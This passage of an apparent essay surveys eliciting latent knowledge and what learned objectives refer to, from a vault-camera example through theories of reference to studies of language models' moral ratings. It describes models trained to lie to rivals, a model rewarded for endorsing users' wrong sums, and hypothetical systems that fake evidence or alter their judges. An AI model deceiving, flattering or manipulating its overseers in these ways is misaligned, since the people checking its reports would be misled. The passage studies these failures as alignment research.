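*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Labels on cases people understand remove the ambiguity if those cases vary enough in the features the system represents. Suppose the system's score is a weighted sum of features. If the features vary independently across the labelled cases, the labels determine every weight. But if one feature is "the diamond is there" and another is "a person would think the diamond is there", the two agree in every case that people understand, so the labels determine only the sum of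 their weights. The condition therefore fails if the system has a good model of its judges.

### How far experiments have separated the two

Researchers can separate truth from the expected answer when they have cases where the two differ and know the truth in them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models on a game in which the model sees a secret 0 or 1 and should report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu then fitted *probes*, simple formulas for predicting the secret from the model's internal numbers. With an ally, the true answer and the answer the game requires are the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be tracking either.

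A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random trial with a 1 above a random trial with a 0, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. On rival trials, probes fitted to ally trials scored 0.006 for one model, while probes fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The probes fitted to both kinds also had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the secret, they may only be detecting a copy of it. To use this remedy in the vault, a developer would need correct labels for tampering that nobody can detect.

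Methods that do without such labels are unreliable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions to answer hard ones. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on math problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

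Label-free methods can do better than human judges, however. In a test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), such a method reached 80% accuracy on a task where human labellers reached 60%, so it can't have been merely copying their mistakes. The same method failed to identify the researchers' preference for poems that mentioned the sun. It finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, which do not include an arbitrary preference of the judges.

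Even an internal feature that seems to represent truth may represent something slightly different. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple notion of truth found in language models as consistency with most of the training data. This matches truth for common facts, but could differ from it where most writers are wrong. Claims that a model's internal state contains knowledge missing from its answers also need careful checks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, in the usual experimental set-up, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes of the model's internal state.

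Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a newer method in which one model describes another model's numerical internal states in words, and a third model tries to reconstruct those states from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the same states. The descriptions also include false claims about the text the described model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training doesn't make these claims less common.

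Developers can also tell a model how its evaluator errs. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' sums, including wrong ones, and stated in each prompt how suggestible the evaluator was. When they then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, it endorsed 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these statements. However, three of the nine training runs showed no such benefit, and the approach requires knowing the evaluator's weakness. As of late 2026, no method reliably produces a direct translator for questions whose answers nobody can check.

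### Caring about things nobody observes

A direct translator can work only if something in the predictor's model corresponds to the human idea of the diamond. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth asks what such a correspondence would be for human values in general. People mostly care about *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to *be* happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them.

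Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds to rank. The person gives low ranks to worlds where news broadcasts show mass graves, but doesn't notice the worlds where a genocide goes unreported. From these rankings, the AI infers that people prefer genocides to be kept out of the news.

More rankings from this person might not help, for a reason that a short derivation in the post's comments makes clear. Let *U*(*z*) be the value someone places on a hidden state of affairs *z*, and let *P*(*z* | *o*, *a*) be the probability they give to *z* after seeing evidence *o* and taking action *a*. Now define a value for the evidence and action alone:

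*V*(*o*, *a*) = the sum, over all *z*, of *P*(*z* | *o*, *a*) × *U*(*z*).

Suppose a vault's owner assigns a value of 100 to the diamond being there and 0 to its being gone, and thinks a clear picture of the diamond makes it 98% likely to be there. A second owner cares only about evidence and assigns the clear picture itself a value of 98. The two would make the same choices, so no one could tell from a record of those choices which owner cared about the diamond. But if a machine could fake a clear picture without either owner suspecting, the fake would give the second owner what he values and the first owner nothing he values.

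Another difficulty is that some things people care about don't exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a ghost. Wentworth doesn't think all human concepts are like this. Trees form a pattern that helps anyone predict the world, so even an alien with very different ideas would probably notice them. A commenter suggests that an AI could work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use the results. Wentworth replies elsewhere in the discussion that even if the AI's model contains the right concept, its designers still need a way to identify that concept and make it the goal.

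### Goals under a new model of the world

The same gap can arise within a single system if its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model, or *ontology*. If an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent must resolve before it can plan towards its goal.

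Suppose the vault system at first represents the diamond as a single object with a location, and its goal is to keep that object in the vault. It later adopts a model that contains only atoms. Over many years, someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one. The diamond has left the vault if the old goal meant keeping those particular atoms there, but not if it meant keeping a crystal with that structure there. Both readings fit everything the system had seen before. Christiano and colleagues mention this slow replacement as a borderline case of theft, and concentrate on clear cases such as a quick swap for a fake.

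One way to carry the goal over is to decide, for each state *s* in the new model, how probable it is that *s* amounts to each state *t* in the old one. If φ(*t* | *s*) is that probability, the new goal can be

*U*_new(*s*) = the sum, over all *t*, of φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*_old(*t*).

This gives every new state a value, but the hard question is now how to choose φ. More observations of atoms won't answer it, because the two readings of "diamond" agree about where all the atoms are.

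Values can depend on mistaken beliefs much more heavily than this. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a culture that justifies almost everything it does as a way of making its ancestors happy. If its members stopped believing that the ancestors still existed, they might abandon the system, continue the ceremonies out of respect for what the ancestors had wanted, or decide that loyalty to the family was what had always mattered. The old goal and the new facts don't determine which of these responses is right. The commenter thinks an AI should learn how people believe such changes *ought* to be handled, so their judgment would help determine the right response.

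### If judgment helps to make things valuable

So far we have treated the fact as the start of the chain, independent of anyone's opinion of it. That is right for the location of a diamond, but many philosophers think it is wrong for value. On a *response-dependent* account, whether a concept applies to a thing depends partly on how suitable judges would respond to it. Being funny is a plausible example. It is hard to see how a joke could be funny if it would amuse nobody, however well they understood it.

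The American philosopher David Lewis defended an account of this sort in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In Lewis's view, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. To value something is to *want to want* it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would stop doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine, as vividly and thoroughly as possible, what the thing would be like.

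If Lewis is right, a system that learns how people would respond has learned something about what value is, not just about a symptom of it. In that case, an objective is not mistaken merely because it tracks judgment. McDowell's idea that people extend "cruel" to new cases through shared reactions supports the same conclusion.

This doesn't vindicate the human simulator, because the labellers' actual responses are rarely the ones that count. Someone who labels a remark in five seconds hasn't vividly imagined being its target. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people judge differently when asked about a rule than when asked about its listed features. A developer therefore has to choose the conditions of judgment, and the most convenient ones are unlikely to be ideal.

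The account also allows people to value things other than their own approval. An owner who fully imagined a vault containing a perfect fake would presumably not value it, even though the same owner would be content when looking at the camera picture. On Lewis's theory, the fake is then worthless to them. Our responses determine which things are valuable, but most of those things are states of the world that we could be wrong about. Likewise, even if human responses help determine that humiliating someone in public is cruel, they don't determine whether the sender of the disguised note was trying to do it.

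Lewis's definition also depends on whose responses count. It refers to "us", and Lewis accepted that different groups might be disposed to value different things even under ideal conditions. For a filter, "we" could be the paid labellers, the website's users or the people who receive the remarks. One person's responses may also vary. Steiner compares goodness to being a heap, which people judge differently in different contexts without an exact definition in mind. If the judges have no settled disposition, a learned objective has no single intended concept to match.

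Lewis also asked whether seasickness and petty sleaze would have been values if people had been disposed to value them above everything else. The answer depends on how one reads the definition. As before, let *w* be a possible situation and @ the actual one.

- On the flexible reading, *x* is a value in *w* if the people in *w* would value it under ideal conditions.
- On the fixed reading, *x* is a value in *w* if the people in @ would value it under ideal conditions.

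Seasickness counts as a value in the imagined situation on the flexible reading but not on the fixed one. Lewis thought the fixed reading made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it, since our values would still depend on how we happen to be.

The choice matters in practice for a machine that can modify its judges, as Hibbard's could. On the flexible reading, the results would be valuable if the modified people still valued them after imagining them fully, so the machine could succeed by changing the standard. Fixing the standard to people as they were before the machine acted prevents this. The fixed standard needn't preserve all their errors, since someone who approves of a cruel custom might stop approving after fully imagining its victims' lives.

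But a fixed standard would also disregard any change in what people would value under ideal conditions, including changes from art, friendship or moral argument. To allow these and exclude manipulation, the designers would need to say which influences are legitimate. They couldn't find out by asking people afterwards, because people who had been successfully manipulated would approve of the manipulation.

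## What a learned objective refers to, theory by theory

When a filter lets the polite note about the failed exam through, its developers will call this a mistake because they assume the filter's verdicts are about cruelty. If the verdicts were about insulting words, the filter would have been right, since the note contains none. A *theory of reference* explains what makes a word, a thought or an internal state about one thing rather than another, and the main theories imply different answers for this filter.

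Suppose the filter reads only the words of a remark. An internal number, *S*, rises when the filter is about to remove something. The developers trained the filter on comments between strangers, and the labellers also saw only the words. *S* is low for the note about the exam and high for "You idiot, you actually did it!", shouted to the winner of a race. Assume the labellers would have allowed both remarks.

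| If *S* is about | Passing the note about the exam is | Removing the shout to the winner is |
|---|---|---|
| cruelty | a mistake | a mistake |
| insulting wording | correct | correct |
| what the labellers would call cruel from the words alone | correct | a mistake |

The filter does exactly the same thing in all three rows, and only the standard for judging it changes.

### Fitting a description

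On a *description theory*, a word refers to whatever best fits the description its user associates with it. If all you believe about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, your word "Gödel" refers to whoever did that. The filter has no beliefs, but the features that raise *S* can stand in for a description. They might include words like "idiot" and "pathetic", the word "you", and comments on someone's ability. Insulting wording fits these features better than cruelty does, so on this theory the filter was right about both remarks.

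The problem with this account is that the filter can't make mistakes if *S* is about whatever raises *S*. Requiring only the best overall fit allows occasional errors, but anything the filter regularly gets wrong, such as polite humiliation, becomes part of the description and no longer counts as an error.

Description theories also give the wrong result for people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. A description theory implies that he said something true about Gödel, because Gödel fits Luke's description.

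### Tracing the history of a word

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the American philosophers who did most to discredit description theories, held a *causal theory* of reference, in which words like Luke's refer because of where they came from. Somebody gave Peano his name, others picked it up, and people kept passing it on until it reached the sentence Luke read.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water" already referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids the two populations had been using the word for. Putnam also observed that people who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, because they rely on experts to know which trees those are.

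Kripke added that names are *rigid designators*, which refer to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "María Corina Machado" is rigid. "The winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize" also refers to her, but if the committee had chosen someone else, the phrase would have referred to that person. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" are both rigid, so they don't refer to two different planets in any possible situation. Lewis's fixed reading of "value", which ties the word to what people in the actual situation would value, makes it rigid in a similar way.

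A forum post from 2026 applies the idea to goals. An animal lives where all food is red and everything red is food, so it would find the same meals by searching for food or for red things. If it moved to a place where food was blue, only searching for food would keep it alive. The post compares searching for food to a rigid designator because it serves the animal's goal everywhere. It compares searching for red things to a description like "the winner of the prize". An observer can test which the animal is searching for by dyeing the food blue. If the animal goes on chasing red things, it was using colour as a stand-in for food. If it follows the food, the observer has ruled out colour but not smell, shape or anything else that still goes with food.

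A developer can test the filter in the same way, by keeping the cruelty and changing the wording. The note about the exam does this, and *S* stays low, so the filter must be responding to the wording. But on the causal theory this doesn't settle what *S* is about, any more than Luke's inability to tell Peano from Gödel settles whom he is talking about. The labellers answered the question "Is this remark cruel?" Their word "cruel" is causally linked to cruel acts through generations of speakers, and *S* behaves as it does because of their answers. If *S* inherits the reference of the label, it is about cruelty, and both of the filter's verdicts are wrong.

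On the causal theory, oddly, identical filters can differ in whether they make a mistake. Suppose two companies train filters on the same comments. One asks its labellers whether each comment is cruel, and the other asks whether it insults the person addressed. All the comments resemble remarks 1 to 6, so the two sets of labels are the same. If the companies also use the same training procedure and the same random starting numbers, their filters will be identical. Yet on the causal theory, only one of the filters makes a mistake when it passes the note about the exam.

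The main objection is that too many things in the filter's history helped to produce *S*, including the wording of the remarks, the labellers' beliefs and their clicks. As with the strawberry and the button, causation alone doesn't single out one of them. For people, Kripke relied partly on intentions. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. A number inside a filter can't intend this, although Luke can. The developers can have such an intention when they name the filter's output "cruel", but then their name for *S* refers to cruelty, and *S* itself may not refer to it.

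### What selection can and can't separate

According to a *teleological theory*, a state is about whatever it has the function of responding to. In the standard example, a signal in a frog's visual system makes the frog snap at passing flies, and natural selection preserved the signal because it helped the frog's ancestors eat. The theory allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet, for example, seems to have made a mistake.

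But the pellet is small, dark and moving. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food, so the signal's history fits "small dark moving thing" as well as it fits "fly" or "food". If the signal means "small dark moving thing", the frog classified the pellet correctly and was just unlucky that it wasn't food.

Training resembles selection in that it keeps changes that bring the filter's answers closer to the labels. In comments between strangers, cruelty, insulting wording and the labellers' opinions nearly always went together. The filter's history, like the frog's, therefore doesn't settle which of these its objective refers to, and there may be no fact about whether passing the note was a mistake. Any predictable errors in the labels would favour the labellers' opinions as the referent, as the plastic strawberries did.

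The philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to resolve the ambiguity by looking at what uses the signal. Snapping benefits the frog only if it catches food, so on her account the signal is about food. By the same reasoning, if the website removes remarks to protect people from cruelty, *S* is about cruelty, and both verdicts are mistakes. But this makes the answer depend on why the website removes remarks. If its operators mainly want to keep their advertisers, *S* is about whatever upsets advertisers.

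A *content pragmatist* would say that there is no hidden fact to find, and that developers may describe *S* as being about cruelty whenever the description is useful. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that this is a real alternative to the three older positions, on which content is non-physical, doesn't exist, or consists in natural facts. She thinks it turns into one of them when examined closely. In the filter's case, either something about *S* makes the description useful, and we are back to looking for a natural fact when we ask what it is, or nothing does, and *S* isn't really about anything.

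### Properties that are easy to refer to

David Lewis thought that how people use a word never narrows its reference down to a single candidate, and that reference also depends on what the world is like. Some properties are more *natural* than others, which means roughly that things with those properties really resemble each other and that the properties figure in the laws of nature. Mass and electric charge are very natural, and being green is more natural than being grue. Other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural of the properties that fit its use. This idea, called *reference magnetism*, would explain why "plus" means addition and not quus.

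On a modest version, naturalness only breaks ties. The filter case has no tie, because insulting wording fits what *S* does better than cruelty does, so passing the note was correct. On a stronger version, a natural enough property can be the referent even if it fits less well. *S* could then be about cruelty, but only if cruelty is much more natural than insulting wording. If cruel acts have nothing in common that can be described in non-evaluative terms, as McDowell thought possible, cruelty doesn't look that natural by the standards of physics. A philosopher who believes in irreducibly evaluative properties could reply that physics isn't the right standard.

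The philosopher Joshua Gert objects that naturalness makes no difference to what colour words refer to. There are many ways to divide up the colours, and if another community drew the line between red and orange somewhere else, its word for red would have a different extension from ours. Nobody would say that the word really referred to our red on the grounds that a law of nature favoured our boundary.

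If Lewis is right, naturalness influences what the filter's learned state is about, but it doesn't affect how the filter classifies cases. Inductive bias influences which rule training produces, and it may favour a different property from the one naturalness favours.

### Meaning as use

In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that for many purposes, the meaning of a word is its use. He also argued that a rule doesn't determine its own applications, and that people apply it the same way because they were trained similarly.

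José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya applied this to AI in 2024. They count a machine as aligned if it carries out instructions as people expect, whatever goes on inside it. People can meet each other's expectations in this way because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. A friend told to "leave the room and don't leave the room" may guess that you want her to stop paying attention but stay in her seat. A program that has only the words needs further instructions, and those need interpreting too. For example, a machine that has to pack as many oranges as possible might squash them. Its programmers can forbid squashing, but they can't list every other way the machine might ruin the oranges.

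Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore recommend training with examples from many settings. The machine would watch people who already understand each other give and follow instructions, and would be given information about their backgrounds. Trainers would tell it whether its attempts were satisfactory but not why, since the machine would have to interpret the explanation too. Developers could also build separate programs for different groups. Their contrast between people and machines fits hand-written programs better than current language models, which have learned from many examples of figurative speech.

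On a use theory, *S* is about whatever standard governs the practice it belongs to. If the operators and users treat removal as a response to cruelty, the filter's verdict on the note about the exam is clearly mistaken, because any competent speaker who knew the facts would call the note cruel. Some new cases have no such answer. Suppose someone sends a grieving man a computer-made video of his dead dog, hoping to cheer him up. If people have not settled whether "cruel" applies, a use theorist can say that the filter's verdict is neither correct nor mistaken until they do. On the causal theory, there could already be an answer that nobody knows. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that new situations limit their proposals, and give the example of a chess player who knocks over some pieces during a timed move. The rules may not settle whether the time spent putting them back counts.

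Use theories have trouble explaining how a whole community can misapply a word. They also have to specify whose use counts, and the filter may change that use. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that philosophers have mostly asked whether models get meaning from a community, and have neglected how the models' outputs then change the community's use. People who grew up using a site that deleted insults and tolerated polite humiliation might come to apply "cruel" only to insults. The filter's classification of the note would then match the new use, though the classmate would be just as humiliated.

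### Referring to elms without recognising them

Someone who can't tell elms from beeches and has to label 50 of each will get about half wrong. Her answers are wrong only because her word "elm" refers to elms. If it referred to whatever she called an elm, she would get them all right.

The same is true of the filter. Suppose a test has 1,000 remarks, of which 100 are cruel. The filter removes the 90 remarks that contain insults, of which 80 are cruel and 10 are friendly. It lets through the other 20 cruel remarks because they are polite. The same 20 people read a cruel remark whatever *S* is about, but the filter has made 30 mistakes if *S* is about cruelty and none if *S* is about insulting wording.

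A filter's state can therefore refer to cruelty even if the filter misclassifies cruel remarks. A theory of reference on which the state refers to cruelty makes these misclassifications count as errors, but it doesn't prevent them. Similarly, the human simulator in the vault example might use "diamond" to refer to diamonds and still report that a stolen diamond was in place.

Counting something as an error does matter to people, because a speaker who learns that a tree is a beech will usually take back what she said and try to do better. The filter can't correct itself this way, so its developers have to notice the error and retrain it, which they can do if they know what *they* meant by "cruel", whatever *S* is about.

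### Whether a language model's words refer

A developer can also build a filter by asking a language model, in English, whether a remark is cruel. The model's answer contains the word "cruel", which raises the question of whether a language model's words refer to anything.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they understand as a relation between form and something outside language. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models pick up patterns in how people describe the world but have no access to the patterns people are describing.

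Mandelkern and Linzen answer with the causal theory. If ants happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, it would not be about anyone. When Luke sends the same sentence in a text message, it is about Peano, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model's training text comes from that community too, so they conclude that the important question is whether the model counts as a member. They think its ordinary way of conversing is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

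*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head but adds Kripke's condition that speakers must intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had replied to a stronger condition, that speakers refer to whatever fits the beliefs they intend to express. Luke's case refutes the stronger condition, since he means to talk about whoever found the proof but ends up talking about Peano. It doesn't refute Kripke's, because Luke meets it. Training makes a model use words much as its sources did, but whether this amounts to an intention is disputed.

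*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that words can refer without any intention on the model's part. It considers a very simple program that chooses each word based on the words before it. If the program uses the previous 999 words, it will mostly copy passages from its training text, and these keep their original meaning, as a photocopy does. Even if it picks single words at random, each one still has a causal connection to words that people wrote. This sort of reference is easy to get but doesn't achieve much, since a photocopier can reproduce the word "cruel", which still refers to cruelty, without being able to judge which forum posts are cruel.

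Other philosophers think that a word's meaning depends less on its link to the world than on its links to other words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this *conceptual role* view, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended in 2022. People can't see or touch quarks or justice, and they learn these concepts largely through their relations to other concepts, which text can convey. The concept of cruelty seems to depend on both kinds of link, because people see and feel cruel treatment but also learn how cruelty relates to intention, blame and apology. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

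*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that inherited reference doesn't explain what inside the model lets the reference guide its behaviour. It also mentions Steffen Koch's argument that models inherit reference for proper names and for what he calls paradigm terms. That argument doesn't automatically extend to value words. Even if a model's word "cruel" refers to cruelty, a separate score that developers train from labels may not be connected to that word.

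Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. They hold that a language model learns these connections from a whole society, and conclude that even models without special training are already aligned to human values "in concept". They suggest that if a model's output implies that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, we might treat this as evidence of a system of moral meaning that exists somewhere in society, rather than as an error.

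That may well be a good way to study a society, but it loses the distinction a developer needs. Almost any moral verdict reflects what some group thinks. If that were enough for a model to grasp morality, its grasp of morality could not explain why some of its verdicts are wrong.

### Moral words on another Earth

The theories so far treat "cruel" much like "water". Whether they work for moral words in general is a separate dispute, which began in the 1980s when the American philosopher Richard Boyd extended the causal theory to ethics. He held that "good" refers to the natural property that regulates people's use of the word, meaning the property whose effects tend, over time, to make what people say about good things roughly true of it.

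For centuries, crowds in England enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear. Later generations paid more attention to the bear's suffering and came to call the sport cruel. On a theory like Boyd's, the earlier crowds could have used "cruel" for the same property as later generations but failed to recognize that the sport had it. A filter trained on the earlier crowds' labels would then refer to that property too, and repeat their mistake about the sport.

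Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with *Moral Twin Earth*. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do, connect the words with people's wellbeing, and usually give them priority over other considerations. But a different natural property regulates their use of the words. Our use might follow the consequences of actions, for example, and theirs a set of duties. On Boyd's theory, "wrong" would then refer to different properties on the two planets, as "water" refers to different substances in the original Twin Earth case. If one of us said that an act was wrong and one of them denied it, both could be right, and the argument would end once they saw that they meant different things. Horgan and Timmons find this unbelievable. They think the two speakers would really disagree, so "wrong" must mean the same on both planets.

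Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson accept that moral words are unusually stable in this way, and explain this stability by reference magnetism. If moral wrongness is a natural enough property, the words on both planets can refer to it despite the differences in use. Gert thinks this explains very little. Dunaway says a property appears in the laws of nature partly because it is natural, and treats naturalness as basic. Gert compares this to explaining why opium makes people sleepy by saying it has a power to cause sleep.

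Gert's own view, *neopragmatism*, starts from what people do with words rather than what the words represent. We use "water" for a stuff in our surroundings, so what it refers to can change with those surroundings. We use "red" to group things by how they look to us, so what it refers to can change with our habits of grouping. People on both planets use "wrong" to regulate what people do. Gert adopts the philosopher Huw Price's suggestion that two beliefs conflict if, other things being equal, they would lead people to make different choices. The two speakers disagree in this sense even if nobody has yet found a property they disagree about.

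A further claim is that the practical role of a moral word determines which property it refers to. Matti Eklund has argued that moral realists who believe that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting are committed to this claim. Schroeter and Schroeter argue in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* that practical role does not determine reference. If it did, the role would at least have to involve more than causing deletions. The filter's state *S* causes the website to delete things, but so would a state that responded to the letter *q*, and nobody would infer that this state was about wrongness.

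Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, defend a description theory called *analytic naturalism*. On this view, "obligatory" refers to whatever best fits the role of obligation in the ordinary moral theory that people share but mostly can't state. The role includes which acts are obligatory and how obligation relates to blame, motivation and reasons for acting. Something can fit the role well overall without fitting all of it, so people can be wrong about some of their obligations. This avoids the worst problem with applying a description theory to *S*, which was that every regular error became part of the description.

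Elliott and Isserow accept that if the twins have a different moral theory, their word "obligatory" may refer to a different property, but they deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. Suppose Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from the other planet, says that it isn't. Each may be saying something true in their own language. But Sonya will also believe that there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano will believe that there are not. At most one of them is right about that, so people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word.

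A second story illustrates this. Kano says that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but on his planet "conscious" means "able to speak". He and Sonya have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Sonya thinks it is wrong to torture beings that can speak too.

*S* would fit the role of cruelty poorly on this account, because it is connected to some words and to the delete command but not to blame, apology or reasons. A language model that can discuss all of these has a state, or many states, that fit the role much better. The table shows what the accounts imply about another filter, which people on Moral Twin Earth trained to detect wrong acts. Someone then uses it on Earth, where it lets through an act that Earth's speakers call wrong and the twins don't.

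| Account | What the imported filter's verdict is about, if it inherits the twins' word | Whether passing the act is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | The property that regulates the twins' use of "wrong" | Not if the act lacks that property, but the filter is then the wrong tool for Earth |
| Horgan and Timmons | The same thing as on Earth | Yes, if Earth's speakers are right about the act |
| Dunaway and McPherson | The natural property that both planets' words refer to | Yes, if the act has that property, whatever either planet thinks |
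| Gert | Wrongness, as both planets use the word to regulate conduct | A moral question, which facts about reference don't answer |
| Elliott and Isserow | Whatever best fits the role of "wrong" in the twins' moral theory | Perhaps not, but the two planets can still disagree about the reasons against the act |

Whichever account is right, people on Earth who want to prevent the act will have to change the filter. Elliott and Isserow's argument is useful for distinguishing a conflict from a difference in meaning. For example, a company whose filter correctly detects insults can still be in conflict with users who wanted protection from cruelty.

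### Whether alignment needs a shared language

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that machines can't be robustly aligned with human values unless they can communicate in language. He doesn't think language would be enough, since people who share a language often have conflicting values.

LaCroix's main argument treats alignment as a *principal–agent problem*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. In economists' models, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can use a suitable contract to get what it wants even from an agent with different goals. Conversely, shared goals don't guarantee success. Suppose one player chooses a number, the other has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They share a goal but will usually fail, because one has information that the other lacks. He concludes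 that alignment is mainly a problem of transferring information. Complicated tasks require complicated information, and natural language is uniquely good at conveying it, because people can combine words into new and arbitrarily precise messages.

He also compares today's objectives with the hand-written rules of early AI. Those rules were too rigid for the real world, and machine learning replaced them with something more flexible. But developers still typically fix the objective in advance. A machine can try to infer the objective from people's behaviour, but many objectives fit the same behaviour, and asking people is usually quicker.

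The result about contracts assumes that the principal can reward or punish the agent effectively, which might not be true of a very capable machine. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation. A task may also require transferring a lot of information without requiring language. For a narrow task like filtering remarks, a developer could add information about the sender, the reader and their history without the filter exchanging sentences with anyone.

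LaCroix doesn't think language models solve the problem. He calls them impressive "syntax engines" and considers their outputs literally meaningless. But he also says that a merely functional grasp of language would be enough to overcome some kinds of misalignment. If so, Mandelkern and Linzen's question matters less to his argument than whether people can give a model information and get it to act accordingly. A moderator built on a language model could ask the note's recipient whether the sender knew she had failed. The answer would help the moderator classify the note whether or not the moderator's own words referred to anything.

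## Language models that match human moral ratings

A moderator built on a language model would rely on moral judgments the model picked up from its training text. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues tested such judgments by asking GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rate 464 short scenarios that people had already rated in earlier psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 means that the two sets of numbers fall exactly on a straight line. Many psychologists took this as a sign that models might replace some human participants.

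A correlation doesn't measure how far apart two sets of ratings are. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the model rates the bad act much more harshly. Matthew Grizzard's group found such a gap when they compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. A filter that removed everything the model rated below −3 would therefore tend to remove more than one that applied the same cutoff to people's ratings.

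### Changing a few words and most of the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the high correlation depended on familiar wording. Dillion's scenarios came from published studies, so the models' training data may have included them or very similar sentences. Schröder's group rewrote 30 of the scenarios, changing the meaning of each but keeping most of the words. In one scenario, for example, they changed "shame" to "shave".

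They recruited people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Some rated the original scenarios and others the rewritten ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

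| Original act | Rewritten act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
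| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | Copying a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the rewritten ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 (GPT-3.5) and 0.64 (Llama). People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points when the wording changed, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved by about 1.2 points, though often on different scenarios from people's. Centaur's extra training on human answers made almost no difference.

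Matching people's ratings of the original scenarios was also easier than it looks. Their average rating for each scenario was either at least 2.4 or at most −1.96, so giving 1 to every good act and −1 to every bad act would have produced a correlation of 0.99 with those averages.

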